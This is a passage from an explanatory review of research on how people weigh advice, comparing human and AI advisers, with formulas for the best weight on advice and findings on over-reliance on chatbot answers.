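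Most of these experiments put students in front of a computer with little to gain or lose. Løhre and Halkjelsvik instead studied a Norwegian television show, *Alle mot 1* ("All against 1"), in which contestants can win up to 100,000 kroner (about $10,000). They estimate things like how many metres a cow walks in 24 hours. Three times in a show, they can get an estimate from family or friends, from celebrities in the studio, or from the average of viewers in their home town, and then revise their own. The 49 contestants gave the advice an average weight of 0.58. They fully adopted it 22 per cent of the time and fully rejected it 12 per cent of the time.

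It isn't clear why the contestants moved so much further towards advice than students do. Money may not be the reason, because contestants with more at stake in the final round gave advice no more weight. It also doesn't seem to be because they asked for help only when they needed it. Many saved their advice for the last rounds, when they had to use it, and they gave it no less weight then. Politeness towards people in the studio is another possible reason, but contestants gave the home-town average, a number on a screen, about as much weight as the celebrities' advice.

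The difficulty of the questions may partly explain this, and so may the number of advisers, because the advice on the show usually came from several people at once. If four people are each as good as the contestant and their mistakes are unrelated, the average of their estimates deserves a weight of 0.8, because all five people should count equally. By that standard, even 0.58 could be too low for a home-town average based on hundreds of viewers. Løhre and Halkjelsvik also cite a study in which general practitioners gave a weight of 0.54 to a cancer-risk algorithm when judging hypothetical patients, so people have moved more than halfway towards advice outside the show too.

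### Why people keep to their own estimates

Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. If you remember that the Suez Canal appears in a novel set in the 1890s, you have some evidence for a late date, but you don't know why the adviser said 1830. People who know more about a subject have more reasons for their own estimates, so this explanation predicts that they will discount advice more, and Yaniv found that they did.

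The thesis chapter *Context of advice* describes an experiment by Trouche and colleagues that is evidence against the explanation that people favour their own estimates because they remember their reasons for them. The researchers secretly swapped the labels, so that participants saw the adviser's number as their own first estimate and their own number as advice. Participants then favoured the number labelled as their own. If they had been relying on remembered reasons, they should have stayed closer to their real first estimate.

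Overconfidence is another explanation, since people who think they are better than the adviser will give the adviser less weight. People do take more advice when a task is hard enough to lower their confidence. In one experiment reviewed in *Context of advice*, participants guessed people's weight from photographs and discounted advice less when the photographs were blurry. But Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, compared overconfidence with the access-to-reasons explanation and concluded that neither was adequate. According to *Context of advice*, participants in that study gave advice too little weight even given their own view of how good they and the adviser were.

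People know how to combine numbers, even if they don't always use advice. Soll and Mannes found that participants tended to average other people's estimates, but often ignored the advice when one of the two estimates was their own. Participants had the same feedback about past accuracy in both cases.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, prevented some participants from forming their own opinion. One group estimated the calories in 20 foods, saw five other people's estimates for each, and then answered again. The other group saw six people's estimates for each food and estimated its calories without being told its name. The final estimates of people who knew the food were off by 76 calories on average, compared with 66 for those who didn't. The people who knew the food were also more confident.

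People who gave a first estimate kept it unchanged 52.5 per cent of the time. In a second experiment nobody gave a first estimate, so typing one in could not have committed anyone to it. People who knew the name of the food were still less accurate, off by 76 calories compared with 66 for people who didn't know it. Being able to form an opinion seems to have been enough to make people give the advice less weight.

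### Whether this is a mistake

Participants in the calorie experiment clearly gave too little weight to the advice. A plain average of a participant's first estimate and the five others was off by only 55 calories. Participants saw all six estimates, but their final answers were only about as accurate as the average of two estimates drawn at random. The advisers were other people who had answered the same questions, so participants had no general reason to give their own estimate more weight than any one adviser's.

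Averaging works because mistakes partly cancel. The Suez Canal opened in 1869. The student who said 1905 was 36 years too late and the adviser who said 1830 was 39 years too early, but the midpoint of their estimates, 1867½, is off by only 1½ years. If the adviser had said 1890, both would have been too late, and the midpoint would be off by 28½ years. That is the average of their two errors, so taking the midpoint would be no better, on average, than picking one of the two estimates at random.

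Psychologists often treat a weight of 0.5 as the correct one and anything less as a bias. That is right only if the judge and the adviser are equally accurate. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, work out the best weight for the general case, assuming that neither person leans consistently high or low and that their errors are independent. Write s for the judge's own typical error and a for the adviser's (strictly, the square root of the average squared error). Then

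best weight on advice = s² / (s² + a²).

If the judge's average squared error is three times the adviser's, the advice should get 3/(3 + 1), or 75 per cent.

Errors are often not independent, because people read the same things and fall for the same misleading clues. If r is the correlation between the two people's errors, the best weight becomes

(s² − r·s·a) / (s² + a² − 2·r·s·a).

Here is what the two formulas give for some simple cases.

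| Own typical error | Adviser's typical error | Correlation | Best weight on advice | Typical error if you split the difference | Typical error at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.8 | 11.2 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 0.2 | 11.2 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.2 | 10.0 |

When two people are equally accurate, shared errors don't change the best weight, but they make averaging less useful. It cuts the typical error from 10 to 8.7 with shared errors, and to 7.1 without them. When the adviser is less accurate than the judge, shared errors also lower the best weight on the advice. In the last row, where the adviser's typical error is twice the judge's and the correlation is 0.5, the best weight is zero.

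On the game show, averaging would hardly have helped, because the contestant and the adviser were on opposite sides of the truth only 20 per cent of the time. Contestants' final estimates were off by an average of 22 per cent of the answer scale. The average error would have been the same if they had ignored all the advice, and 21 per cent if they had always averaged their own estimate with the adviser's.

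If errors are independent, the average weight of 0.39 is optimal for someone whose adviser has a typical error 25 per cent larger than her own. Even when the two are equally accurate, that weight adds little error, provided everyone moves about that far. For example, if both have typical errors of 10, someone who always moves 40 per cent of the way towards the advice ends up with a typical error of 7.2, compared with 7.1 at the optimal weight of 0.5. But if she instead adopts the advice 40 per cent of the time and ignores it otherwise, her average weight is still 0.4 but she is no more accurate than without advice. Her typical error remains 10 because each final estimate is just one person's guess.

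This makes outright refusal a bigger problem than the low average. Refusing is still sensible if the adviser is much less accurate than you. If your errors are independent, splitting the difference beats keeping your own estimate unless the adviser's typical error is more than about 1.7 times yours. Bednarik and Schultze also allow for people misjudging how good the adviser is. They find that roughly weighting the estimates by accuracy usually beats picking one, while plain averaging is safest when the difference in ability is small or hard to see.

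*Context of advice* argues that habitually discounting advice could be reasonable given what advice is normally like. A colleague who discourages you from applying for a promotion may want the job, and even a well-meaning friend has probably spent less time on your problem than you have. People may bring this caution into the laboratory, where it doesn't help them. A later chapter of the same thesis, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, accepts that participants would earn more in these experiments by taking more advice, but points out that trusting too much can be very harmful outside the laboratory.

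This account of where the habit comes from is plausible, but it fits less well with how people treat obviously bad advice. *Context of advice* reviews a 2017 experiment in which participants gave some weight to numbers they knew came from a random number generator, about as much as they gave to advice from people who weren't described as experts. A cautious person should have given the random numbers no weight. Caution also can't easily explain why people give eight advisers together about the same weight as two, since eight people are much less likely than two to share a private motive for misleading someone.

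People may adjust too little for the quality of their adviser. The average weight they give to advice in Bailey and colleagues ranges only from 32 per cent for a poor adviser to 48 per cent for a good one. If errors are independent, an adviser whose typical error is twice the judge's should get a weight of 20 per cent, and one whose typical error is half the judge's should get 80 per cent. On this reckoning people give bad advisers too much weight and good ones too little, so the term "egocentric" fits only their response to good advisers.

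The same arithmetic applies to an AI. If its typical error on a type of question is a third of the user's, and their errors are unrelated, the best weight on its estimate is 0.9, and a user who averages the two estimates will do worse on average than one who adopts the AI's. If its typical error is three times the user's, the best weight is 0.1. Someone asking a chatbot for an estimate usually doesn't know which case is closer to their own.

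## Whether people weigh advice from AI differently from human advice

People who don't know how accurate an adviser is can guess from other things they know about it, such as whether it is a person or a machine. Researchers isolate the effect of knowing this by giving everyone the same advice and randomly telling some people that it came from a person and others that it came from an AI or an algorithm.

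Comparing how people respond to real AI and human advisers doesn't isolate the effect of the advice coming from an AI. If people move further towards a chatbot's estimates than towards a colleague's, they may think better of chatbots. But the chatbot's estimates may also have been more plausible, or at a different distance from people's own first estimates, and that distance itself affects how much weight people give advice.

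### Algorithm aversion

Long before running any tests, psychologists suspected that people reject machine advice. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies in which statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations better than people did. Experts tended not to believe such results. A later review of 136 studies found an average advantage of 10 per cent for the formulas.

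In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this reluctance and tested a possible cause. In their first study, 361 people acted as university admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates, using eight facts from each application, such as test scores and essay quality. A statistical model made the same predictions. Before the main task, some participants saw how the model did on 15 students, some saw how they did themselves, some saw both, and some skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for the next ten students would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

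Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by betting on the model's forecasts, compared with $1.38 by betting on their own. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to bet on their own forecasts. Across five studies, 83 per cent of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to choose it.

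Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable. In the largest study, 1,036 people forecast how American states rank by number of airline passengers. Those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only six. People who had seen its results expected about 15. But the bet depended on whether the model forecast better than they did, and its average error was about half of theirs.

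The effect was not always large. Some participants in the airline study thought the model was more likely than they were to get a state exactly right. Of these, 63 per cent bet on the model if they hadn't seen its results, and 55 per cent did if they had seen its results, including its mistakes.

### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested whether people weigh the same advice differently when it is labeled as coming from an algorithm rather than from people. The advice was the average of earlier participants' estimates. Both labels were true, because averaging is a simple algorithm. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw the advice of 163 pounds (he weighed 164) and guessed again. In other experiments, people predicted where a song would place on the next Billboard chart, or how attractive and funny a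 stranger would find a possible date.

| Task in Logg and colleagues | Weight on advice labelled human | Weight on the same advice labelled algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Man's weight | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Chart position of songs | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Man's weight, repeated with students | 0.35 | 0.50 |

People gave more weight to the algorithm's advice every time, which Logg and colleagues call algorithm appreciation. They asked 119 researchers in their own field to predict the result for romantic attraction. On average, the researchers expected people to favour the human advice by about as much as people actually favoured the algorithm's.

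In a further experiment, people favoured the algorithm but still relied on it too little. The 671 participants got advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that combined 314 people's estimates. They gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. Advice from one equally good person deserves a weight of about 0.5, and an average of 314 people's estimates deserves a weight close to 1, so participants underweighted both, and the algorithm's advice by more.

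Experts responded differently from the public in a study by Logg and colleagues, who asked 70 people working in American national security and 301 members of the public to make four estimates and forecasts. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from people. When it came from an algorithm, their final forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

### How both results can be right

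The participants in *Algorithm appreciation* never learned how accurate the algorithm was. Some groups in Dietvorst and colleagues' *Algorithm Aversion* also saw no results, and Logg and colleagues point out that those groups either preferred the model or were indifferent. The experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* show that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, although later authors have cited the paper as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general.

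Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues reran the airline task with 403 people who had seen no forecasts. When the alternative was another participant's forecast, 88 per cent chose the algorithm, compared with 66 per cent when it was their own forecast. Some apparent dislike of algorithms is therefore the ordinary preference for one's own judgement. That preference can't fully explain Dietvorst and colleagues' result, because in one of their studies 354 people chose between the model and somebody else's forecasts, and seeing the model's mistakes still made them less likely to choose it.

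The two teams also asked for different decisions. Dietvorst and colleagues made people stake their whole bonus on one forecaster, while most of Logg and colleagues' participants could move part of the way towards the advice. Someone might move 40% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate (a weight of 0.4) and still refuse to let the algorithm decide alone.

Whether people give more weight to advice labelled as AI or as human can depend on the task. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, gave each of 436 people one of four tasks: dating paintings, recognising American cities, guessing incomes from census data or spotting sarcasm in online posts. The advice was the same under both labels, and everyone read that the adviser was 80 per cent accurate. People changed their answers more often when they thought the advice came from an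 AI, except on the sarcasm task, where they changed them more often when they thought it came from people.

These differences matched what participants believed about the tasks. Between 62 and 67 per cent thought an AI would do better than the average person on paintings, cities and incomes, while 80 per cent thought people would do better on sarcasm. Among people who used the advice, the label made little difference to how far they moved their answers towards it. The label therefore seems to mainly affect whether people use advice at all, which is the first stage in Himmelstein and Budescu's model.

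### Experiments with language models

When Logg and colleagues asked people to define an algorithm, the most common answer was some kind of mathematics or calculation. People may expect something quite different from a chatbot that writes essays, so the older results may not apply to it.

Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, had 118 Berkeley students answer multiple-choice questions on 25 academic subjects. All the advice came from GPT-3.5, a language model made by OpenAI, but half the students thought it came from an "expert". The label made no significant difference, but the experiment was too small to rule one out. The estimated advantage of the AI label was 0.03, with a margin of error of about 0.12 either way, so it could have been as large as most of the differences that Logg and colleagues found. The AI was also compared with an unnamed expert, who is a more credible adviser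 than an ordinary participant. The students learned the right answer after every question, so they had many chances to see the adviser make mistakes.

Fu and Hanaki (2024) compared advice from ChatGPT with advice from fellow students in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*. In the experiment, which they extended in 2025, students at the University of Osaka read 30 Japanese news articles. People had written some of the articles, an early language model had written others, and the rest began with human text and continued with machine text. The students estimated what percentage of each article a person had written, saw an estimate from ChatGPT or another student, and answered again.

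The 87 students in the original sessions gave advice from ChatGPT an average weight of 0.59 and advice from other students 0.33. Accuracy hardly justifies the difference, because ChatGPT's estimates and the students' were both off by about 28 percentage points on average. But the two groups didn't see identical numbers, so some of the gap may come from how far the advice was from people's first answers.

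In 2025 Fu and Hanaki added advice from 11 linguists. New participants gave the linguists' advice a weight of 0.55, ChatGPT's 0.51 and earlier students' 0.32. The linguists, who weren't paid for accuracy, were off by about 31 points, slightly more than ChatGPT or the students. Participants didn't know how accurate anyone was, and they seem to have trusted the sources that sounded qualified. Whether people appear to favour AI advice therefore depends on which humans it is compared with.

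Participants gave ChatGPT's advice less weight in 2025 than in the original sessions. Fu and Hanaki suspect this is because beliefs about AI detection had changed. They had also moved a questionnaire about those beliefs to before the task, so the sessions differed in more than their date.

### The same advisers under two measures

The formula used to measure influence can change which adviser seems to have the most. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people on a university course played a city manager forecasting quantities such as applications to a grant programme. They made a forecast, saw a number from one adviser and forecast again. The game described the adviser as the city's own AI system, an outside personal AI assistant or a human expert, although the researchers had set all the numbers in advance. Each participant played two rounds with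 each adviser.

| Adviser | Pooled weight | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| The city's AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The city's AI ranks first by the pooled weight and last by the average, although both are calculated from almost exactly the same answers. Liu and Sinchaisri calculated the average by working out the weight in each round, then averaging within and across participants. The pooled weight comes from a simple regression of the kind Rebholz and colleagues use, in which rounds with a large gap count for much more.

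Suppose someone is 10 units from the advice in one round and moves 2, then is 100 units away in another and moves 60. The weights are 0.2 and 0.6, which average 0.4. The pooled weight is

(10 × 2 + 100 × 60) / (10² + 100²) ≈ 0.60.

The pooled weights in the game are higher than the averages because people moved a larger share of the way toward the advice when it was far from their own forecast. This difference was greatest for the city's AI. The average describes a typical round, while the pooled weight mostly describes rounds where the advice differed greatly from the participant's forecast.

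Both rankings are weak evidence about AI. The pooled estimates are very uncertain (the 95 per cent interval for personal AI runs from 0.36 to 0.70), and none of the differences between the averages is statistically significant. Each adviser also came with different forecasting problems, always in the same order, so even a clear difference might have been due to the problems. A reader who saw only the pooled weight for personal AI, 0.55, would conclude that people usually moved more than halfway towards the advice, but the average weight was 0.41, which is close to the usual figure for human advisers.

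### What the meta-analyses add

Meta-analyses reach different averages, partly because they include different kinds of response. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that this aversion varies with the setting and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Only about 15 per cent of the results measured behaviour. Someone can dislike the idea of an AI adviser and still move towards its estimate, so this average doesn't contradict the greater weight that Logg and colleagues found.

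*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes a rule for when people are averse to AI and when they appreciate it. The meta-analysis covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. Coders rated whether AI seemed more capable than people in each setting and whether the task called for treating someone as an individual. Jackson Lu, one of the authors, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only when it seems more capable and personal treatment seems unnecessary.

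Vodrahalli and colleagues' sarcasm task fits the part of the rule about capability. Romantic attraction fits the rule less well, since it seems highly personal, yet people still gave the algorithm more weight. Perhaps they saw it as an ordinary forecast because the date was not their own.

Much of the algorithmic label's effect may come from what it suggests about the adviser's quality. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey and colleagues), making an adviser sound good instead of neutral increased the weight people gave the advice almost as much as the algorithmic label did in Logg and colleagues' experiments. People who give more weight to an algorithm's advice may expect it to be better at guessing how much someone weighs, without liking algorithms in general.

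Stating the adviser's accuracy should remove this effect if people believe the statement. Vodrahalli and colleagues stated it, and the label still mattered. Their participants may have doubted that an AI could be 80 per cent accurate at detecting sarcasm, or the label may have influenced them in some other way.

### What a label experiment leaves out

Real AI advice differs from human advice in more than its label. A chatbot may write a longer, more fluent answer than a friend would and give reasons for its suggestion. Most of the experiments above reduced the advice to a number or a single answer, which makes the comparison fair but removes these differences.

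Zhang's experiment comes closest to testing them, because half the students also saw a written justification. The justification did not significantly increase the weight students gave the advice overall, but it helped them tell correct advice from incorrect. But GPT-3.5 wrote the justifications under both labels, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-3.5's writing is more persuasive than a person's.

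To separate the effect of the label from the effect of the advice itself, an experiment would need advice written by people and advice written by an AI, with each piece shown under both labels. Suppose people give human-written advice a weight of 0.35 when it is labeled as human and 0.45 when it is labeled as AI, and they give AI-written advice a weight of 0.60 when it is labeled as AI. The label would account for 0.10 of the total difference of 0.25, and the advice itself for the other 0.15. An experiment that showed just the human-written advice under both labels would find only the 0.10.

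Label experiments also show the advice to everyone, whereas an AI outside the laboratory influences only those who consult it. In ten further rounds of the city-manager game, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's forecast. They saw it in 51 per cent of rounds when the code had four characters, and in 20 per cent when it had ten and the time limit was shortest. The harder codes always came later, so boredom may explain some of the decline. Twenty of the 69 participants did not see the personal AI's forecast in any of these rounds.

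## Accepting right and wrong answers from AI

Many questions that people ask an AI have only two or three possible answers. A hotel review, for example, is either genuine or fake, so a person judging it can't move partway towards the AI's answer. Researchers instead count how often people end up with the AI's answer. If the researchers know the correct answer, they can also count how often people were right to accept the AI's.

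### Agreement and switching

Suppose a woman judges 100 hotel reviews, sees an AI's verdict on each, and then judges them again. Her first answer matches the AI's on 70 reviews and her final answer matches it on 82, so her agreement rate is 82 per cent. She changed to the AI's answer on 12 of the 30 reviews on which they disagreed at first, which is a switch rate of 40 per cent. (This assumes that she never abandoned an answer that the AI shared.)

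The agreement rate can be high even when people hardly follow the AI. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings with the help of an AI tool. Eight of the radiologists made a provisional diagnosis for each finding before they saw the AI's. Their final diagnoses matched the AI's 89 per cent of the time, but they revised only 5 per cent of the provisional diagnoses that had differed from the AI's. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, so seeing the AI's answers can't have raised the agreement rate by even one percentage point.

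These radiologists and the AI agreed so often because most findings are absent from most X-rays. The AI marked 11 per cent of the possible findings as present, and the radiologists marked 14 per cent. If both had marked findings at random at those rates, they would still have agreed 78 per cent of the time.

### Sorting answers by who was right

A switch rate of 40 per cent could be too high or too low, depending on which answers the woman changed. Suppose that the AI was right about 80 of her 100 reviews, and that her answers went like this:

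| Her first answer | The AI's answer | Number of reviews | Her final answer matches the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 |

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) counts only the two middle rows. It leaves out cases in which the person's first answer already matched the AI's, as do Guo and colleagues and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025).

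On this definition, over-reliance means giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and under-reliance means keeping a wrong answer when the AI has the right one. Schemmer and colleagues measure how well people avoid each mistake with a ratio:

relative AI reliance = wrong answers corrected by switching / wrong answers that the AI contradicted with a right one

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / right answers that the AI contradicted with a wrong one

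They are the rates of correct switching and of correctly holding firm. The woman corrected 10 of 20 wrong answers, so her rate of correct switching is 50 per cent. She kept 8 of 10 right answers, so her rate of correctly holding firm is 80 per cent.

Other researchers count any final answer that matches a wrong AI answer as over-reliance, even if the person gave that answer first. The AI was wrong about 20 reviews and the woman's final answer matched it on 12 of them, so her over-reliance is 60 per cent by this broader count, compared with 20 per cent by the narrower one. Her under-reliance falls from 50 per cent by the narrower count to 12.5 per cent by the broader one, because the broader count includes in its total the 60 reviews that she and the AI both got right from the start.

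Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found that about ten used the broader count and about ten the narrower one. The remaining two used a scheme that labels switching to a right answer "beneficial over-reliance". A reader can't compare two studies' rates of over-reliance without checking which count each used.

A chatbot's answer may not fit in the table because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, it can be partly correct. If someone accepts a plan with four good steps and one dangerous one, calling the whole answer right or wrong doesn't show that they accepted both good and dangerous advice.

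### Telling good advice from bad

Someone who accepts every AI answer switches 100 per cent of the time when the AI is right, but never holds firm when it is wrong. Someone who ignores the AI scores 0 per cent on switching and 100 per cent on holding firm, and someone who tosses a coin to decide scores about 50 per cent on both. In each case the two rates add up to 100 per cent, because the person switches equally often whether the AI is right or wrong. The sum exceeds 100 per cent only if the person switches more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

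The woman with the hotel reviews switched to 50 per cent of the AI's right answers and 20 per cent of its wrong ones, a gap of 30 percentage points, so she had some ability to tell good advice from bad. But she got 78 answers right, and she would have got 80 if she had accepted everything the AI said.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios in an online experiment with 200 people, each of whom judged 16 hotel reviews. The AI was usually 86 per cent accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong about half of them. Among people who saw only the AI's verdict, the rate of correct switching was 29.6 per cent and the rate of holding firm was 71.9 per cent. People therefore switched to wrong answers 28 per cent of the time, almost as often as they switched to right ones. They were reluctant to switch and showed almost no ability to tell when they should. On their own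 they were right only 55.5 per cent of the time, so they had little basis for judging the AI's verdicts. The researchers, however, took the high rate of holding firm as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

Other participants also saw which words in the review had most influenced the AI. They switched to 38.9 per cent of right answers and 30.6 per cent of wrong ones. The gap between the two grew from about 1 point to about 8, but each rate is uncertain by several points, so the improvement may be due to chance.

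*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a much larger analysis, also found people reluctant to switch to the AI's answer. It combined ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. People's first answers differed from the AI's in about a third of cases. In those cases, they switched to the AI's answer 34 per cent of the time when it was right and 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

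Berger and colleagues explain these figures with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. The theory supposes that each piece of contrary advice strikes a person as more or less convincing, and that she changes her answer if the advice clears some bar. Lowering the bar makes her accept more right answers and more wrong ones. To accept more right answers without also accepting more wrong ones, she has to get better at telling them apart. The researchers conclude that people couldn't tell good advice from bad well enough and also set the bar too high.

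The high bar reduced people's accuracy by an estimated 10 percentage points when they disagreed with the AI. The AI was right and the person's first answer wrong in 21 per cent of all cases, while the reverse was true in 13 per cent. Someone who accepted the AI's answer in every disagreement would therefore have been right in about 62 per cent of them, compared with about 52 per cent for people who decided case by case.

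Berger and colleagues propose that, instead of the AI advising a person, the two answer separately and a second person settles any disagreement without seeing the AI's answer. In simulations with the existing data, this procedure was more accurate than giving people advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the first person and the AI disagreed, the second person sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time if it was right and 53 per cent of the time if it was wrong. The procedure therefore seems to gain mostly by adopting the AI's answers more often, and to be only slightly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The procedure also needs a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task.

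Nobody can be expected to score 100 per cent on both ratios, because people have no way to notice some AI mistakes. Guo and colleagues therefore compare people's accuracy with the best anyone could achieve by combining the person's own answers with the AI's, and with the accuracy of either set of answers alone.

### When nobody records a first answer

Researchers who don't collect first answers can still use a control group to estimate what share of people an AI persuaded, as in the example of the 100 people with job offers. If they do this separately for questions the AI got right and questions it got wrong, they get a rough version of the two ratios.

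Giving an answer before seeing the AI's can change how people respond to the AI. The other 11 radiologists in the study by Fogliato and colleagues saw the AI's diagnoses together with the X-rays. They agreed with the AI on 91 per cent of findings, compared with 89 per cent for those who diagnosed first. When the AI marked a finding as present, they marked it too 71 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who diagnosed first.

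The study also allows a second estimate of the AI's influence, based on the red triangle that the tool displayed next to any finding it was at least 60 per cent confident was present. Findings just below and just above that cut-off should be much alike, apart from the triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start marked 20 per cent of the findings just below the cut-off and 48 per cent of those just above it, an increase of 28 points. For those who diagnosed first, the figures were 25 and 40 per cent, an increase of 15 points. They had made nearly all their diagnoses before any triangle appeared, so part of their increase probably came from differences between the X-rays. The triangle's extra influence on the radiologists who saw it from the start is therefore better estimated by the difference between the two increases, 13 points.

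Diagnosing before seeing the AI's advice seems to have made the radiologists less likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The study had only 19 radiologists, so it could easily have missed a modest difference in accuracy. According to *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), earlier research found that answering first reduces over-reliance on an AI's mistakes, but that experts who do so may also ignore an AI that is more accurate than they are.

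In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people gave a first answer before they saw the AI's. These studies probably underestimate how much an AI influences people who ask it before making up their minds.

### A chatbot that was often wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people choose whether to consult the AI and didn't ask them for an answer first. Their three experiments, with a small additional online sample, involved 1,372 people and 9,593 answers. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

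In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o next to the questions. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and a wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. Participants with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half the questions. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent if it was wrong.

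People working alone answered 45.8 per cent of the questions correctly. People with access to the chatbot answered 71.0 per cent correctly when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong, including questions on which they didn't consult it. Access to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong (15 according to the paper's summary).

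People accepted four in five wrong answers but lost only 14 points, because they didn't always consult the chatbot and would often have been wrong without it. Out of 100 questions on which the chatbot would give a wrong answer, people consulted it on about 53 and gave its answer to 42. If they were typical of people working alone, they would have got about 24 of those 53 right without the chatbot. With it they got about 10 right, or 14 fewer. They would have got the other 28 of the 42 wrong anyway. This assumes that having a chatbot available didn't affect people's reasoning on the 47 questions where they didn't consult it.

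The chatbot's wrong answers were always the tempting ones, which makes the 79.8 per cent even harder to interpret. Someone who already thinks the ball costs ten cents, asks the chatbot and reads "ten cents" counts as having followed it, although it merely agreed with her. The figure is therefore the rate at which people who consulted the chatbot gave the same answer as it did, and the rate at which they switched to its answer must have been lower. People might also reject other kinds of mistake more often, because a mistake that matches their own hunch is harder to notice than an arbitrary one.

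These results look like the opposite of what Berger and colleagues found, which was that participants rejected 80 per cent of wrong answers. Part of the difference comes from whom the researchers counted. Berger and colleagues included only people who had started with the right answer, while Shaw and Nave included everyone who consulted the chatbot. But a large difference remains on a like-for-like basis, because losing 14 of 24 right answers is a loss of almost 60 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the ten datasets. Shaw and Nave's participants may have been so much easier to mislead because they hadn't committed to an answer, because they asked for help only when they wanted it, or because the chatbot explained its answers.

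Shaw and Nave call their finding "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Participants' confidence fits this description, averaging 77 per cent with the chatbot and 65 per cent for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. But the experiment did not measure how carefully people checked the answers. Someone who thought hard, made the usual mistake and then found that the chatbot agreed would look the same in the results as someone who copied its answer without thinking.

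With a 30-second time limit in the second experiment, people accepted wrong answers 72.3 per cent of the time, close to the 74.6 per cent without the limit.

In the third experiment, pay and feedback made people reject wrong answers more often. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent for people without pay or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92.2 per cent compared with 87.6 per cent, so they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

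However, pay and feedback also made people better at the questions themselves. Everyone answered one question without the chatbot, which allows a comparison:

| Questions answered correctly | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| With the chatbot, when it was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| With the chatbot, when it was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

The chatbot's wrong answers lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points for people without pay or feedback and by 19 points for people with both. In each group, that is a little under 30 per cent of the questions people would have got right alone. Pay and feedback seem to have led people to reject more wrong answers largely by helping more of them find the right answer. There is no sign that they kept people who would have been right alone from being misled. This comparison is rough because accuracy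 without the chatbot was measured with only one question per person. The experiment also can't separate the effect of pay from that of feedback, which gave people a chance to learn how often the chatbot was wrong.

### Following more without judging better

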